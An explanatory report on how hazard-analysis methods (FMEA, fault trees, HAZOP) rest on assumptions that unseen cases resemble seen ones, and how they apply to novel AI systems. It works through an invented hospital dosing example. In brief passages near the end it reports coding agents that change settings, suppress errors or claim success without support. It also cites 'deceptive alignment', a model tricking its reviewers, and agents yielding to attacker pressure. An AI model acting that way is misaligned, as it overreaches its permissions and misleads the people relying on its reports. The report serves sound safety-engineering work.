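# Uniformity assumptions in hazard analysis of novel AI systems

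## Hazard analysis and the assumption that unseen cases resemble seen ones

In hazard analysis, safety engineers work out how a system could cause harm, through what chain of causes, and how likely that is, usually before the system goes into service. The practice developed around missiles, aircraft and nuclear plants, and its two best-known methods are failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis.

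Both methods assume that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones in the respects that matter to safety. Engineers seldom have to state this uniformity assumption, and with something as familiar as a water pump they hardly notice they are making it. But it is the main point in dispute when the system is an AI that has been in use for only a few weeks.

### The basic terms

A *hazard* is a state of a system that can lead to harm under unfavourable surrounding conditions, such as a steam boiler that has run dry while its burner is still lit. *Risk* combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, for example a one in a hundred thousand chance per year of an explosion that kills somebody in the boiler room. A *failure mode* is one way in which a part or function can fail. For the boiler's feed pump, failing to start is one failure mode, and stopping after it has started is another.

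A *random failure* comes from a process such as wear, as when a pump's bearing seizes after some thousands of hours, and engineers can measure its rate over many similar parts. A *systematic failure* is built in through design, specification or training, and it recurs whenever its conditions recur. For example, if a programmer types the wrong low-water limit into the controller, every boiler of that model will run dry at the same gauge reading.

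Wear and shared flaws require different uniformity assumptions. To apply a bearing's failure rate to the next pump, an engineer needs that pump to be like the earlier ones in make, load and upkeep. The wrong low-water limit has no such rate. It is in every copy, and the harm it does depends on how often the water gets that low. Here the *operational profile*, the range of situations a system encounters in use and how often it encounters each, has to stay the same. Backup parts also help much less against a shared flaw than against wear. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a set of identical valves, all of which can fail at once from a single manufacturing defect or a single sensitivity to their surroundings.

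Standards for road vehicles make a similar distinction. As Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, ISO 26262 covers risks from system failures. ISO 21448 covers risks that arise when nothing has broken, because the specification has gaps, performance has limits, or people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. For example, ISO 21448 applies when a camera system works exactly as built but mistakes a cyclist at dusk for part of a hedge. This is also a systematic failure, and systematic failures are the more important kind for AI because a trained model does not wear out.

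### Two methods and where they came from

An FMEA is a table of the ways each part or function of a system could fail and what would follow. *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (US Department of Defense, 1980) includes a worksheet for this. Each row lists a part and its function, a failure mode and its probable causes, and the effects on the part, the next level up and the whole system. It also lists how an operator would notice the failure and a severity class, from "catastrophic" (death or loss of the weapon system) to "minor" (an unscheduled repair). The analyst treats each failure as the only one in the system, with some exceptions, such as failures that nobody could detect. Designers can use the resulting list of single failures to remove the worst ones while the design is still cheap to change.

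Accounts of the method's origin differ a little. The engineering association IEEE, in *Failure Mode Effect & Criticality Analysis (FMECA)*, traces it to a US military procedure of 1949. The cover of the 1980 standard lists only two Navy documents from the 1970s as predecessors, and the Society of Automotive Engineers had published an aerospace version in 1967. Richard Harpster, in a comment published by Quality Digest (2024), reports that the Department cancelled the standard without a replacement in 1998, though military quotations still list it as a requirement. For this report, it matters that the Department excluded software from the standard's scope.

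A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from a harmful event back to its causes. The analyst picks one such event, the "top event", and identifies its direct causes, then the causes of those, until the branches end in basic events such as a jammed valve or a missed signal. Logic gates join the levels. An OR gate means that any one cause is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur together. Teikari (2014), in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, gives a small example in which either of two pumps can fill a tank alone. The tank goes short only if both pumps fail, so an AND gate joins the two pump failures at the top, and an OR gate joins the four possible causes of each failure. The tree therefore yields sixteen pairs of basic events. Each pair is enough to cause the top event, but neither event in the pair is enough alone. Engineers call these pairs minimal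 cut sets. If the analyst also has a probability for every basic event, the tree gives a probability for the top event. Stamatelatos and colleagues caution that a tree covers only one top event and, of the faults that could lead to it, only those the analyst judged realistic.

Ericson's *Fault Tree Analysis* (2000) credits H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Laboratories with devising the method around 1961 to study the launch control system of the US Air Force's Minuteman nuclear missile. Boeing then applied it to the whole weapon. Boeing's 1963 *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* cites the Bell report of September 1962 and assigns seven contractors, including Boeing, to analyse their own equipment. The aim was to find the probability of an inadvertent or faulty launch. Boeing began using the method on commercial aircraft in about 1966, and the nuclear power industry adopted it in the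 following decade. According to IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis*, the method now has an international standard, IEC 61025, and many safety frameworks require it.

The version of Minuteman that Boeing analysed had not yet entered service, so there was no operating record of accidental launches to count. But the contractors did have failure rates for electronic parts. Under the plan's ground rules, they had to assume that failures occur at random, take rates from the parts records, and extend each branch down to the level where a probability "can be readily substantiated". This let them reason from familiar parts to an unfamiliar whole. Much of the present disagreement is about whether a similar method exists for AI systems.

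Stamatelatos and colleagues recount that analysts on NASA's Apollo programme once calculated the chance of sending astronauts to the Moon and bringing them back, and got an unacceptably low figure. The result discouraged NASA from using quantitative risk analysis, so the agency relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident of 1986.

### Hume's argument

*Inductive inference* is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. The philosopher David Hume raised the classic doubt about it in the eighteenth century. Its conclusion can be false even when every observation is true. In *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, Ratti gives the example that even if every apple anyone has cut open had seeds, the next one may have none.

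In *A Tale of Two Nortons*, Skeels sets out Hume's argument that induction has no rational justification. The observations behind an inductive conclusion do not guarantee it, so a person who draws it needs a further premise, such as "the future will resemble the past". That premise needs support too. Logic alone cannot supply it, because the world could change tomorrow without contradiction. So far the future has generally resembled the past, but concluding from this that it will do so again is another inductive inference. Justifying that inference by the same rule is circular, while a different rule would need its own uniformity premise, which would need support in turn, and so on without end.

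Hume's argument applies to any prediction from past cases, whether about the boiling point of water or a language model, so it cannot help an engineer decide which predictions to trust. Anyone who rejects a safety claim about an AI system on Hume's grounds alone would also have to reject the claim about the feed pump.

The two do differ on a narrower question, which is whether a particular resemblance holds for a particular system. People can collect evidence on this, and some answers are better than others. Teikari notes that a valve that only has to stay open probably has a completely different failure probability from a valve of the same model that must keep opening and closing. An engineer who applied the figure for one duty to the other would be making a mistake about valves, and might discover it by checking the maintenance records for an afternoon. Neither the mistake nor its correction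 would depend on Hume's general doubt.

Ratti adds that the narrower question is unavoidable because granting that nature is uniform does not tell us in which respects it is uniform. Tomorrow's world could still resemble today's if the sky stayed blue but apples no longer had seeds. The principle therefore supports no definite prediction until somebody specifies which features will stay the same. (The philosopher John Norton goes further and argues that facts about the subject, rather than any general rule, justify each inductive inference.) Safety claims about AI systems, and disagreements about those claims, depend on which features are expected to stay the same.

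### Two meanings of "inductive"

*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published and other industries adopted, classes FMEA as an "inductive" method and the fault tree as a "deductive" one. Neurohr and colleagues still follow this usage. These engineering terms could easily mislead a reader with a background in philosophy into concluding that FMEA suffers from Hume's problem and that fault trees escape it.

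The engineers use the two terms for directions of search. In an "inductive" method the analyst supposes a fault and looks for its effects, while in a "deductive" one the analyst supposes the effect and looks for the faults. Stamatelatos and colleagues also use the clearer terms "forward-stepping" and "backward-stepping". The 1981 handbook by Vesely and colleagues added to the confusion. They first define induction much as a philosopher might, as reasoning from individual cases to a general conclusion, but then give the example of asking how the loss of a control surface would affect an aeroplane's flight. That example doesn't generalise from cases. If the engineer has a correct model of the aeroplane, the answer more or less follows from it, which is close to deduction in the philosopher's sense. Vesely and colleagues also call the fault tree "Sherlock Holmesian", on the grounds that Holmes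 was an expert in deduction. Ratti cites Holmes as the famous illustration of *eliminative induction*, in which the reasoner rules out hypotheses until one remains, though Ratti doubts that this really counts as induction.

Both methods depend on induction in Hume's sense. The logic that joins the events in a fault tree is deductive, and so is most of the tracing of effects in an FMEA, but analysts learn which failure modes to include and how often each occurs largely from experience with earlier parts. The Department of Defense preferred tests on the actual equipment under identical conditions of use. Where such tests were lacking, it sent analysts to a handbook of failure rates or to experience with similar items in similar use. Using data from similar items relies on the uniformity assumption. Calling fault tree analysis "deductive" therefore does not make the probability it gives for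 the top event any more certain.

### What makes an AI system novel

A plant engineer who installs a valve can draw on decades of records from thousands of others. There are physical reasons to expect the new valve to behave like them, since its makers used the same drawing and steel and it will corrode in the same way. The records supply both its failure modes (sticking open, sticking shut, leaking) and their rates. When analysts lack data on a new design, Stamatelatos and colleagues advise them to bracket its performance with generic data or with "heritage" data from predecessors.

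A *novel AI system* is one with too little relevant operating history to supply its failure modes or their rates. Time could supply the missing history. A language model that has answered millions of questions in a chat window has a history, but if a hospital sets it to adjust drug doses, little of that history may be relevant to the new job, just as a valve's record in one duty is weak evidence about its performance in another. Novelty also varies within one installation. The processors and power supplies that run the model have failure records as good as any valve's, so an ordinary fault tree will handle them, but the model's learned behaviour has no such records.

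The other main difference is that nobody wrote down the system's behaviour as a specification against which an inspector could check it. In *supervised learning*, where a program learns from examples that people have labelled, an algorithm searches for a rule that fits the examples. Ratti describes a rule for telling French bulldogs from Boston terriers by measurements such as height and weight. Many rules make about equally few errors on the dogs already measured but disagree about dogs nobody has measured. The examples don't determine which rule is right for those dogs, so the choice depends on preferences that the designers have built into the method, knowingly or not. The uniformity assumption is therefore made twice. The system works only if new cases resemble the ones it learned from, and the analyst who vouches for it also assumes that its future behaviour will resemble its behaviour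 so far.

Vesely and colleagues point out that a design change produces a new system, which needs its own analysis. They apply this quite strictly, treating a four-engined aircraft that has lost one engine as a different system with different landing characteristics. Valve makers rarely change their designs, and an engineer can usually identify what has changed. But AI developers may release several versions of a model in a year. Retraining can alter millions or billions of the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and there is no drawing on which to mark what stayed the same. A record that takes two years to build may therefore describe a model that is no longer in use.

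People who accept all of this still hold four different views about what to do. Some think the standard methods will work once analysts adapt them. Others would start from the whole system and how people and machines control it, rather than from parts that fail. A more demanding view is that developers must argue for each resemblance case by case, with evidence. The most sceptical view is that past observation cannot support the safety claim at all. The underlying disagreement is over whether a list of hazards can be complete, how much analysts can infer from a record without failures, and whether tests and earlier models resemble the system in use.

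## Where failure mode tables and fault trees rely on that assumption

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to propose a dose for every drug order. A second program, the checker, screens each proposal and blocks doses that look wrong, and a pharmacist approves or rejects the rest. The example and all its figures are invented. It is simple enough to show each point where a safety team would rely on past cases.

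### One row of a failure mode table

The team begins with an FMEA, and the first row covers the language model. The model's function is to propose a suitable dose from the patient's record, and the failure mode is that it proposes a wrong one. The team can think of three causes: the model might read a weight in pounds as kilograms, confuse milligrams with micrograms, or follow an outdated guideline. The immediate effect is that a wrong dose goes to the checker, and the final effect is that a patient takes it and may die.

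*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes the usual hospital procedure for the next step, scoring. The team rates severity, occurrence and detection, typically from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three to get a *risk priority number*. A high detection score means that the failure is likely to go unnoticed.

The team gives severity a 9 because twice the right dose of a blood thinner can kill. It gives occurrence a 3, which on this hospital's scale means about one proposal in a hundred. It gives detection a 4, which means the checker and the pharmacist together would miss between one in a thousand and one in a hundred of the errors. The product is 9 × 3 × 4 = 108, out of a possible 1,000.

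The team would use this number to decide which failures to deal with first. Whether 108 counts as high depends on the hospital. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of FMEA in hospital care for children and adolescents, includes studies that set the threshold for high risk at 65, 150 and 212.5, though they did not all use the same scale.

Of the three scores, occurrence depends most directly on past cases of the failure, because the team has to know how often it happens. Severity depends mainly on pharmacology. Doctors know what a double dose does from earlier patients, but the harm is the same whether a colleague or a language model proposed the dose. In *Use of failure mode and effect analysis to reduce patient safety risks*, a study of people buying prescription drugs from online pharmacies in China, the team could estimate occurrence from records of earlier adverse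 events or its members' own experience.

Detection scores can also depend on past cases. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which covers quality checks in radiotherapy, assigns each detection rank an estimated percentage of failures that go unnoticed, starting from 0.01% at rank 1. Scoring a failure mode on a scale like that means estimating how often the failure would go unnoticed.

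A hospital team assessing a new model has no earlier events to count, so it would need another basis for scoring occurrence. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) analysed a car's collision-avoidance system and took each component's complexity into account when scoring occurrence. This is sensible, but it assumes that complexity is related to failure in this system as it was in earlier ones. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an illustrative entry for "deceptive alignment", which it attributes to training that rewards a model for tricking its human reviewers. It rates the severity as catastrophic and the occurrence as "low but non-zero", with no count of past cases to support the occurrence rating.

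Shebl and colleagues also object to multiplying the scores. The scores only rank failures, so a severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and the product has no clear meaning. A trivial failure with scores of 3 for severity, 9 for occurrence and 4 for detection would get 108, the same total as the dose example. In that example, one more point of severity raises the total to 120, while one more point of occurrence raises it to 144. The total is therefore most sensitive to occurrence, the score for which the team has the least evidence.

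Even teams with records can score failures inaccurately. Shebl and colleagues recruited two teams at English teaching hospitals to analyse the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin, then compared the results with three years of incident reports. The teams expected most of their listed failures to happen at least once a month, while staff who had reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. An incident database contains only what staff report, which may explain part of this difference.

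Nine of the 22 relevant incidents were of kinds that the teams had not identified, and seven of those nine were omitted doses. The researchers also asked 56 other staff to comment on the tables. Only three replied, but one noticed that the teams had left out failures in checking for allergies and in recording patients' weight.

### The fault tree for a wrong dose

The FMEA row doesn't show how failures combine, and Stamatelatos and colleagues warn against stitching such rows together into a fault tree. The team therefore draws the tree from the top. The top event is "wrong dose reaches patient", and below it is an AND gate with three inputs:

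- the model proposes a wrong dose (probability 0.01)
- the checker misses it (0.1)
- the pharmacist misses it (0.05)

All three have to happen, so the team multiplies: 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 5 wrong doses in 100,000 orders.

Below the first input, an OR gate joins the three causes from the FMEA row. The probability for an OR gate with inputs A and B is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), where subtracting the last term avoids counting the overlap twice. When the probabilities are small, the overlap is tiny and analysts usually ignore it. If the model misreads the weight in 0.004 of orders, confuses units in 0.003 and follows an outdated guideline in 0.003, the gate's probability is about 0.01.

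This tree has three minimal cut sets (smallest sufficient combinations of failures), and each combines one model error with a miss by the checker and a miss by the pharmacist. The set with a misread weight contributes 2 in 100,000, and the other two contribute 1.5 in 100,000 each. The tree is useful to the hospital because it shows that no single listed failure can harm a patient, and that recording every weight in kilograms would reduce the estimate from 5 in 100,000 to 3.

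Multiplying the three figures is legitimate only under a condition. The general rule for this AND gate is

P(wrong dose reaches patient) = P(model errs) × P(checker misses, given that the model erred) × P(pharmacist misses, given both).

This rule always holds, but it requires the checker's miss rate for this model's errors. Teikari points out that simply multiplying the basic probabilities works only if the basic events are independent. Suppose the checker's miss rate of 0.1 came from a trial on doctors' mistakes. By using it here, the team assumes the checker will catch the model's mistakes just as often.

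### Five places where analysts assume resemblance

Between them, the table and the tree rely on the uniformity assumption in five places:

1. The listed failure modes are the only ones that matter.
2. Measured rates stay constant, so a model that got one dose in a hundred wrong last month will do the same next month.
3. Failures are independent, or they depend on one another in the same way as before.
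4. Conditions in use match conditions in the test, including the mix of drugs and patients.
5. Rates from similar systems apply to this one, such as a miss rate for pharmacists at another hospital.

Hardware engineers usually state that they assume constant failure rates. In the handbook by Stamatelatos and colleagues, a part with failure rate λ fails within time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt), which is roughly λt when λt is below 0.1. They explain that the formula assumes the part doesn't age and that early testing has removed defective parts. A language model's error rate can change without any ageing, for example if doctors write their notes differently once they know a machine reads them.

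People can also change a failure rate on purpose. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a model that detects phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving away passwords. Attackers who have failed a hundred times use what they learned to design the next attempt. A simple risk estimate that treats each attempt as independent and equally likely to succeed would therefore understate the chance that an attacker eventually succeeds.

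Analysts also routinely borrow failure rates. Stamatelatos and colleagues reproduce sample Space Shuttle data in which three failure modes of a burst disk (a seal designed to give way under pressure) all have the same rate, 2.55 in 100,000. The columns for past failures and exposure contain zeros, so the rate presumably came from similar parts or from experts, and the analysts gave it a wide margin of uncertainty. As with valves, there are physical reasons to expect one disk to behave like another, but such reasons are harder to give for two language models, even from the same supplier.

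### When the checker has the same blind spots

Suppose the hospital trained its checker on the same past prescriptions that the language model learned doses from. If those prescriptions contain a habitual mistake, both programs may have learned to treat it as normal. The checker still catches 90% of doctors' errors, as it did in its trial, but it misses 60% of the model's. The estimate becomes 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000, which is six times the original, although the model's and the pharmacist's error rates have not changed.

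A figure like 0.6 can arise without complete agreement between the programs. If the checker misses every error that comes from a shared blind spot and a tenth of the rest, the figure reaches 0.6 when shared blind spots account for only five-ninths of the model's errors.

Engineers have long known that this kind of dependence can make an estimate badly wrong. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider three backup components, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is 1 in a billion. If 1% of failures have a cause that affects all three, the chance rises to 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times higher.

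The standard remedy is to add common causes to the tree as a separate branch. The most widely used model for this has a "beta factor", the fraction of a component's failure rate that comes from causes it shares with the other components. Analysts estimate beta from past failures, which assumes that the components will fail together as often as such components did before. That may be reasonable for valves, but a new language model and a new checker have no shared history from which to estimate beta.

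Kaestner, in *Risk and Planning for Mistakes*, a set of course slides on software engineering for AI, warns that several models trained to vote on an answer may learn the same mistakes, especially from biased data. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, a paper for a conference on probabilistic safety assessment, proposes treating AI as a dependent failure mode where current practice assumes independence. This seems right as a default. However, Valiaveedu doesn't develop the idea or offer a way of estimating how strong the dependence is, and the tree needs that number. (It is something people can measure, at least for systems that already exist.)

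Valiaveedu recommends a "Guardian Angel", a conventional system with fixed behaviour that runs in parallel and takes over when the risk rises. Kaestner similarly suggests fixed rules for important inputs. In the hospital, this could be a table of maximum doses that pharmacists wrote by hand. The table wouldn't contain mistakes that a program picked up from old prescriptions, but it would be no help with a drug that nobody had added to it.

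The pharmacist may also depend on the checker. According to *When Silence Signals Safety*, an editorial on AI in prescription checking, staff may take the absence of an alert as confirmation that an order is correct. A pharmacist who used to examine every order might then only glance at those without an alert. If that doubled the pharmacist's miss rate, the final result would also double.

When analysts don't know how strong a dependence is, Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend trying pessimistic values to see how much the answer changes. If the checker misses all of the model's errors, the result is 5 in 10,000, and if the pharmacist misses them all too, it is 1 in 100. Because of uncertainty about dependence alone, the answer could be up to 200 times the original estimate. A hospital might reasonably refuse to rely on the original estimate until someone has tested the model, checker and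 pharmacist together.

### When the test left out the new drugs

The model's error rate of 0.01 came from a test on common drugs with long-established doses. Suppose the rate is 0.05 for drugs new to the market, because the model was trained on few examples of their use. If the checker also has the shared blind spots, the result for these orders is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.0015, or 15 in 10,000, which is thirty times the original estimate.

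The rate for the hospital as a whole depends on how often doctors prescribe the new drugs. If those drugs make up a tenth of all orders, the overall rate is 4.2 in 10,000, and if they make up half, it is 9 in 10,000. A change in doctors' prescribing habits can more than double the rate even if the model and the checker stay the same.

A larger test of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem. Running the model on a million orders for common drugs would measure its error rate on those drugs very precisely, but the hospital would still know almost nothing about its errors on the new drugs. Stamatelatos and colleagues make a similar point about hardware. A component in a database often matches the one in the design only approximately, and they note that the resulting uncertainty can be much larger than the statistical uncertainty in the failure rate.

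Valiaveedu suggests dividing the inputs into ranges and recording failures separately for each. Engineers can run software many thousands of times, so they may get better data than they would for physical components. The hospital could keep one error rate for established drugs and another for new ones. But somebody has to think of that division before the test, and the next difference that matters may be one nobody thought of, such as whether patients have had part of their stomach removed. Valiaveedu also warns that a model can do well under controlled evaluation and then perform significantly worse across the full range of situations in use.

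### When a path is missing from the tree

Even if the original figures are all correct, a patient can still receive the wrong dose. The pharmacist often has two patients' records open at once, and in 1 order in 10,000 the software attaches the approval to the wrong record. The model proposes the right dose for the first patient, the checker correctly passes it and the pharmacist correctly approves it, but the dose goes to the second patient, for whom it is far too high.

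This path is twice as likely as everything in the original tree combined. To include it, the team would put an OR gate at the top, with the old AND gate on one side and the mix-up of records on the other. The mix-up is a minimal cut set with one member. The total probability becomes about 1.5 in 10,000, and a perfect checker would reduce it only to 1 in 10,000 because the checker cannot detect this error.

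| What changes | Model errs | Checker misses | Pharmacist misses | Wrong doses per 100,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original estimate) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Checker has the model's blind spots | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 30 |
| The same, for orders of new drugs | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 150 |
| Original figures plus the unlisted path | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 15 |

The unlisted path, the mix-up, is probably the hardest of these problems to find, though it doesn't produce the largest number in the table. The team could discover the blind spots the checker shares with the model by testing the checker on the model's own errors, and the problem with new drugs by testing the model on them. But the team would never find the mix-up by collecting better data on the three listed events.

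Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, identify the list of failure modes as a main weakness of the classical methods when analysts apply them to AI. These methods assume that people can broadly identify and specify the failure modes in advance. Jackson and colleagues think the methods work well for engineered systems with well-understood components but fit language models poorly unless significantly adapted, because language models work in open-ended settings, reach their outputs by opaque means and can fail in ways that hide the error.

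Fault tree practice already makes an exception for a similar case, human error. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise analysts to include errors of omission, such as an astronaut failing to activate a system. They say that analysts generally leave out errors of commission, in which someone does something inappropriate, because it is difficult to bound what a person might do or estimate how likely it is. A language model that proposes a wrong dose is making an error of commission.

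Broader entries would cover more of the model's errors but tell designers little about what to fix. "Proposes a wrong dose" covers every wrong dose, whatever the cause, so at that level the team can't have missed any of the model's errors. Kaestner recommends always listing a wrong prediction as a possible failure of a machine-learning component, but calls it a very coarse failure mode that analysts may be unable to break down further. A broad entry also wouldn't have helped with the mix-up of records, because the model's proposal was correct.

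### Tables and trees without numbers

Many analysts never put probabilities into their tables and trees, so the objections about rates don't apply to their work. As Stamatelatos and colleagues emphasise, a fault tree is a qualitative model, and the numbers are an optional addition. Teikari goes further, arguing that analysts must leave the numbers out for software. Software always does the same thing in the same circumstances, so it is either correct or incorrect, and if engineers knew it was incorrect they would fix it. This argument fits a language model less well, because suppliers often run these models with some randomness, so the same order can produce different doses.

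Without its probabilities, the hospital's tree doesn't depend on rates being constant, carrying over from the test, or applying to a different pharmacist. It still shows that a wrong dose from the model has to get past both the checker and the pharmacist. But the team has to be right about this, and about what belongs in the tree. If night-shift nurses sometimes read the proposed dose off the screen and give it before anyone has approved it, the AND gate is wrong with or without probabilities.

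For conventional software, engineers can often check this structure against the design. Teikari describes a Korean project on nuclear reactor protection systems in which analysts prepared a small fault tree for each type of standard logic block, then assembled the full tree by following the diagram that connected the blocks. This was possible because the engineers knew what each block was supposed to do. Even so, Teikari says that the failure modes of software components are "generally unknown" and that identifying them takes expert experience. A language model has no diagram of logic blocks to follow, so the team has to rely more on its experience of other systems.

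If the list of failure modes, the structure of the fault tree and the probabilities are right, the logic gives the right answer for a language model as much as for a pump. These methods therefore do more than project the past into the future.

Defenders of the methods can add that the exact numbers often don't matter much. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past fault trees, fewer than 20% of the basic events accounted for more than 90% of the top event's probability. The gaps between important and unimportant events were so large that the ranking generally didn't depend on precise data.

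This answers some of the objections well. In the hospital's tree, the misread weight remains the top-ranked cause even if the checker's miss rate is wrong by a factor of six, as long as the checker misses all three kinds of error equally often. But a ranking covers only the events in the tree. The original ranking left out the mix-up of records, which accounts for two-thirds of the wrong doses that reach patients when calculated with the original figures.

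## The view that standard methods can be adapted

The hospital team missed the mix-up of records because nobody asked what else could happen to an approval. Another standard method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), makes teams ask that kind of question. Chemical engineers developed it in the 1970s, and Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describe how it works. A team of experts divides the system into functions and combines each with short guide words such as "more", "less", "late" and "other than". Each combination suggests a deviation from what the designers intended, and the team then looks for causes, consequences and safeguards. For the invented hospital, a HAZOP might include these rows:

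| Function | Guide word | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a dose | more | The dose is too high |
| Propose a dose | late | The proposal appears after a nurse has given the old dose |
| File the approval | other than | The approval goes to another patient's record |

The last row is the mix-up. The team could have found it this way even if no hospital had ever recorded one. (They would still have had to list filing the approval as a function, and somebody would have had to take the question seriously at the end of a long meeting.)

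### What carries over to AI

People who want to keep the standard methods value them chiefly because they organise a team's judgement. A table, a tree or a set of guide words can do this even before the team has any failure rates.

Engineers and regulators also know these methods well. Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025) note in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* that the car industry's quality standard requires FMEA and that separate versions exist for designs, production processes and whole systems. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), cited in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), applies the production version to the steps developers follow to build a model. An inspector who has read a few hundred FMEA tables can probably tell a careful one from a superficial one, which would be harder with a new method. But familiarity can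 also make the analysis routine, and Younus and colleagues report that companies often treat FMEA as a compliance exercise.

Analysts have adapted standard methods before by keeping the procedure and widening the range of failures they consider. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published guidance on HAZOP for computer-controlled plants in 1991, and later work extended HAZOP to human factors. Analysts also included human error in fault trees, though mostly errors of omission.

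Finally, many AI failures seem to fall into recurring types, which can be listed in a failure mode table. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) examines 170 test episodes in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) behaved unsafely. Four causes accounted for 143 of them. The most common was weak reasoning about who had the authority to give an instruction, with 48 episodes, followed by giving in to pressure from an attacker, with 40. The episodes involved twelve models, so the failures weren't specific to one product. But a program generated the test scenarios, and the mix of failures in real use could be quite different.

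There is also evidence from real use. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) bases its classification on 397 failures in the research literature and 1,196 on the software-sharing site GitHub. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) uses incident reports on coding agents and finds that agents unable to finish a task often change the computer's settings, suppress error messages or claim success without support, when they should stop. A team analysing a new coding agent should include these three behaviours in its table.

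### Adapted guide words and worksheets

Qi and colleagues made an early attempt to adapt HAZOP to systems that learn. Their example is an underwater robot that uses a camera and an image-recognition model to find its dock. They run the analysis at three levels: the whole robot, the process of building the model, and the model's internal layers.

The extra levels let the team trace a failure further back. At the level of the robot, the team can apply the guide word "no action" to the flow of camera data and predict that the robot will drift off course. One remedy is a backup acoustic guidance system. The team can also list "misclassification" as a cause of crashes at this level, but can't trace its source there. One level down, the team can apply the guide word "wrong" to the labelling of training images, identify human mislabelling as a cause, and add a check on the labels.

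Some existing guide words needed new meanings. "Less", which once meant too little water, now means too little data. Qi and colleagues also added words such as "perturbed", for data that an attacker has altered. They concede that experts choose guide words subjectively, and that the method links the levels only if people happen to use the same word at each.

HSE has since funded a broader proposal. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) adapts four methods together and applies them to a self-driving cart that moves materials around a factory. The slides include a disclaimer that they don't necessarily reflect HSE policy.

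The first method is HAZOP with new guide words, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". An engineer who had never trained a model could follow every step. Applying "misinterpretation" to the cart's sensor input produces a specific deviation, in which the cart mistakes a reflective floor for open space. The worksheet lists glare and poorly calibrated sensors as possible causes, and a collision with a person as a possible consequence. Remote override and emergency stop buttons are already in place, and Chambers recommends checking sensor data in real time and testing the cart in all the surroundings it is likely to encounter.

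The second is FMECA, which is FMEA with a ranking by criticality. The top entry is a vision system that misreads its surroundings in unfamiliar light. This failure scores 9 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 7 for detection, which multiply to 315. Contaminated training data comes second at 216. The ranking depends on the occurrence scores, but Chambers cites no failure records for them. If the vision system's occurrence score were 3 instead of 5, its total would be 189 and contaminated data would come first.

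The third is a fault tree for a collision, in which the basic event "insufficient or biased training data" appears twice. The tree therefore shows that one bad data set can cause trouble in two places.

The fourth, layers-of-protection analysis, takes the frequency of a triggering event and multiplies it by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed. Chambers's trigger is a navigation error that arises because conditions have changed since training, and its assumed frequency is once in ten years. Four safeguards then have to fail before the cart hits something:

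- the cart's own anomaly detector (probability 0.1)
- an operator's remote override (0.1)
- a second collision-avoidance system that uses laser ranging (0.01)
- a hard-wired emergency stop that an operator has to press (0.1)

The result is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001, or one collision in a million years. The target is one in 100,000 years.

The worksheet also has a column for whether each safeguard is independent. Chambers notes there that the anomaly detector may fail along with the main AI if both learned from similar data, and that operators get tired. But the calculation still gives both safeguards full credit. If the detector shares the main AI's blind spot and offers no protection, the result is one collision in 100,000 years, exactly on target. If an operator who misses the chance to override also misses the emergency stop, the result is one in 10,000 years, ten times the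 target rate. The adapted worksheet rightly includes independence, but someone still has to measure it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the evidence on how well controls work for frontier AI (the most capable general models) as severely limited.

Other British guidance takes a similar view. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) keeps HAZOP, FMECA, fault trees and the usual guide words. It adds failure events for AI components, such as a shift in the data they receive, and suggests including a data scientist in the team. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the safety consultancy Adelard for the Office for Nuclear Regulation, recommends that analysts examine the whole system before the AI component. They then use guide words to check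 whether known AI "pathologies", such as hallucination (making things up) or drifting data, could occur in that component.

These adaptations are not settled practice. The IET warns that following its guidance may not be enough to comply with the law, and Adelard lists a broad base of AI pathologies and matching guide words as future research. Chambers calls the adapted methods an initial step and says they could help with "simple" AI systems.

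### Giving each step a probability

*Quantitative risk modelling* extends the logic of the fault tree from faulty equipment to whole chains of events, including what people do. The analyst splits a threat into steps, estimates a probability for each, and combines them with the number of attempts and the harm from each success. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to criminals and spies who use AI in cyberattacks. Their basic formula is

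expected yearly harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × P(success) × harm per success.

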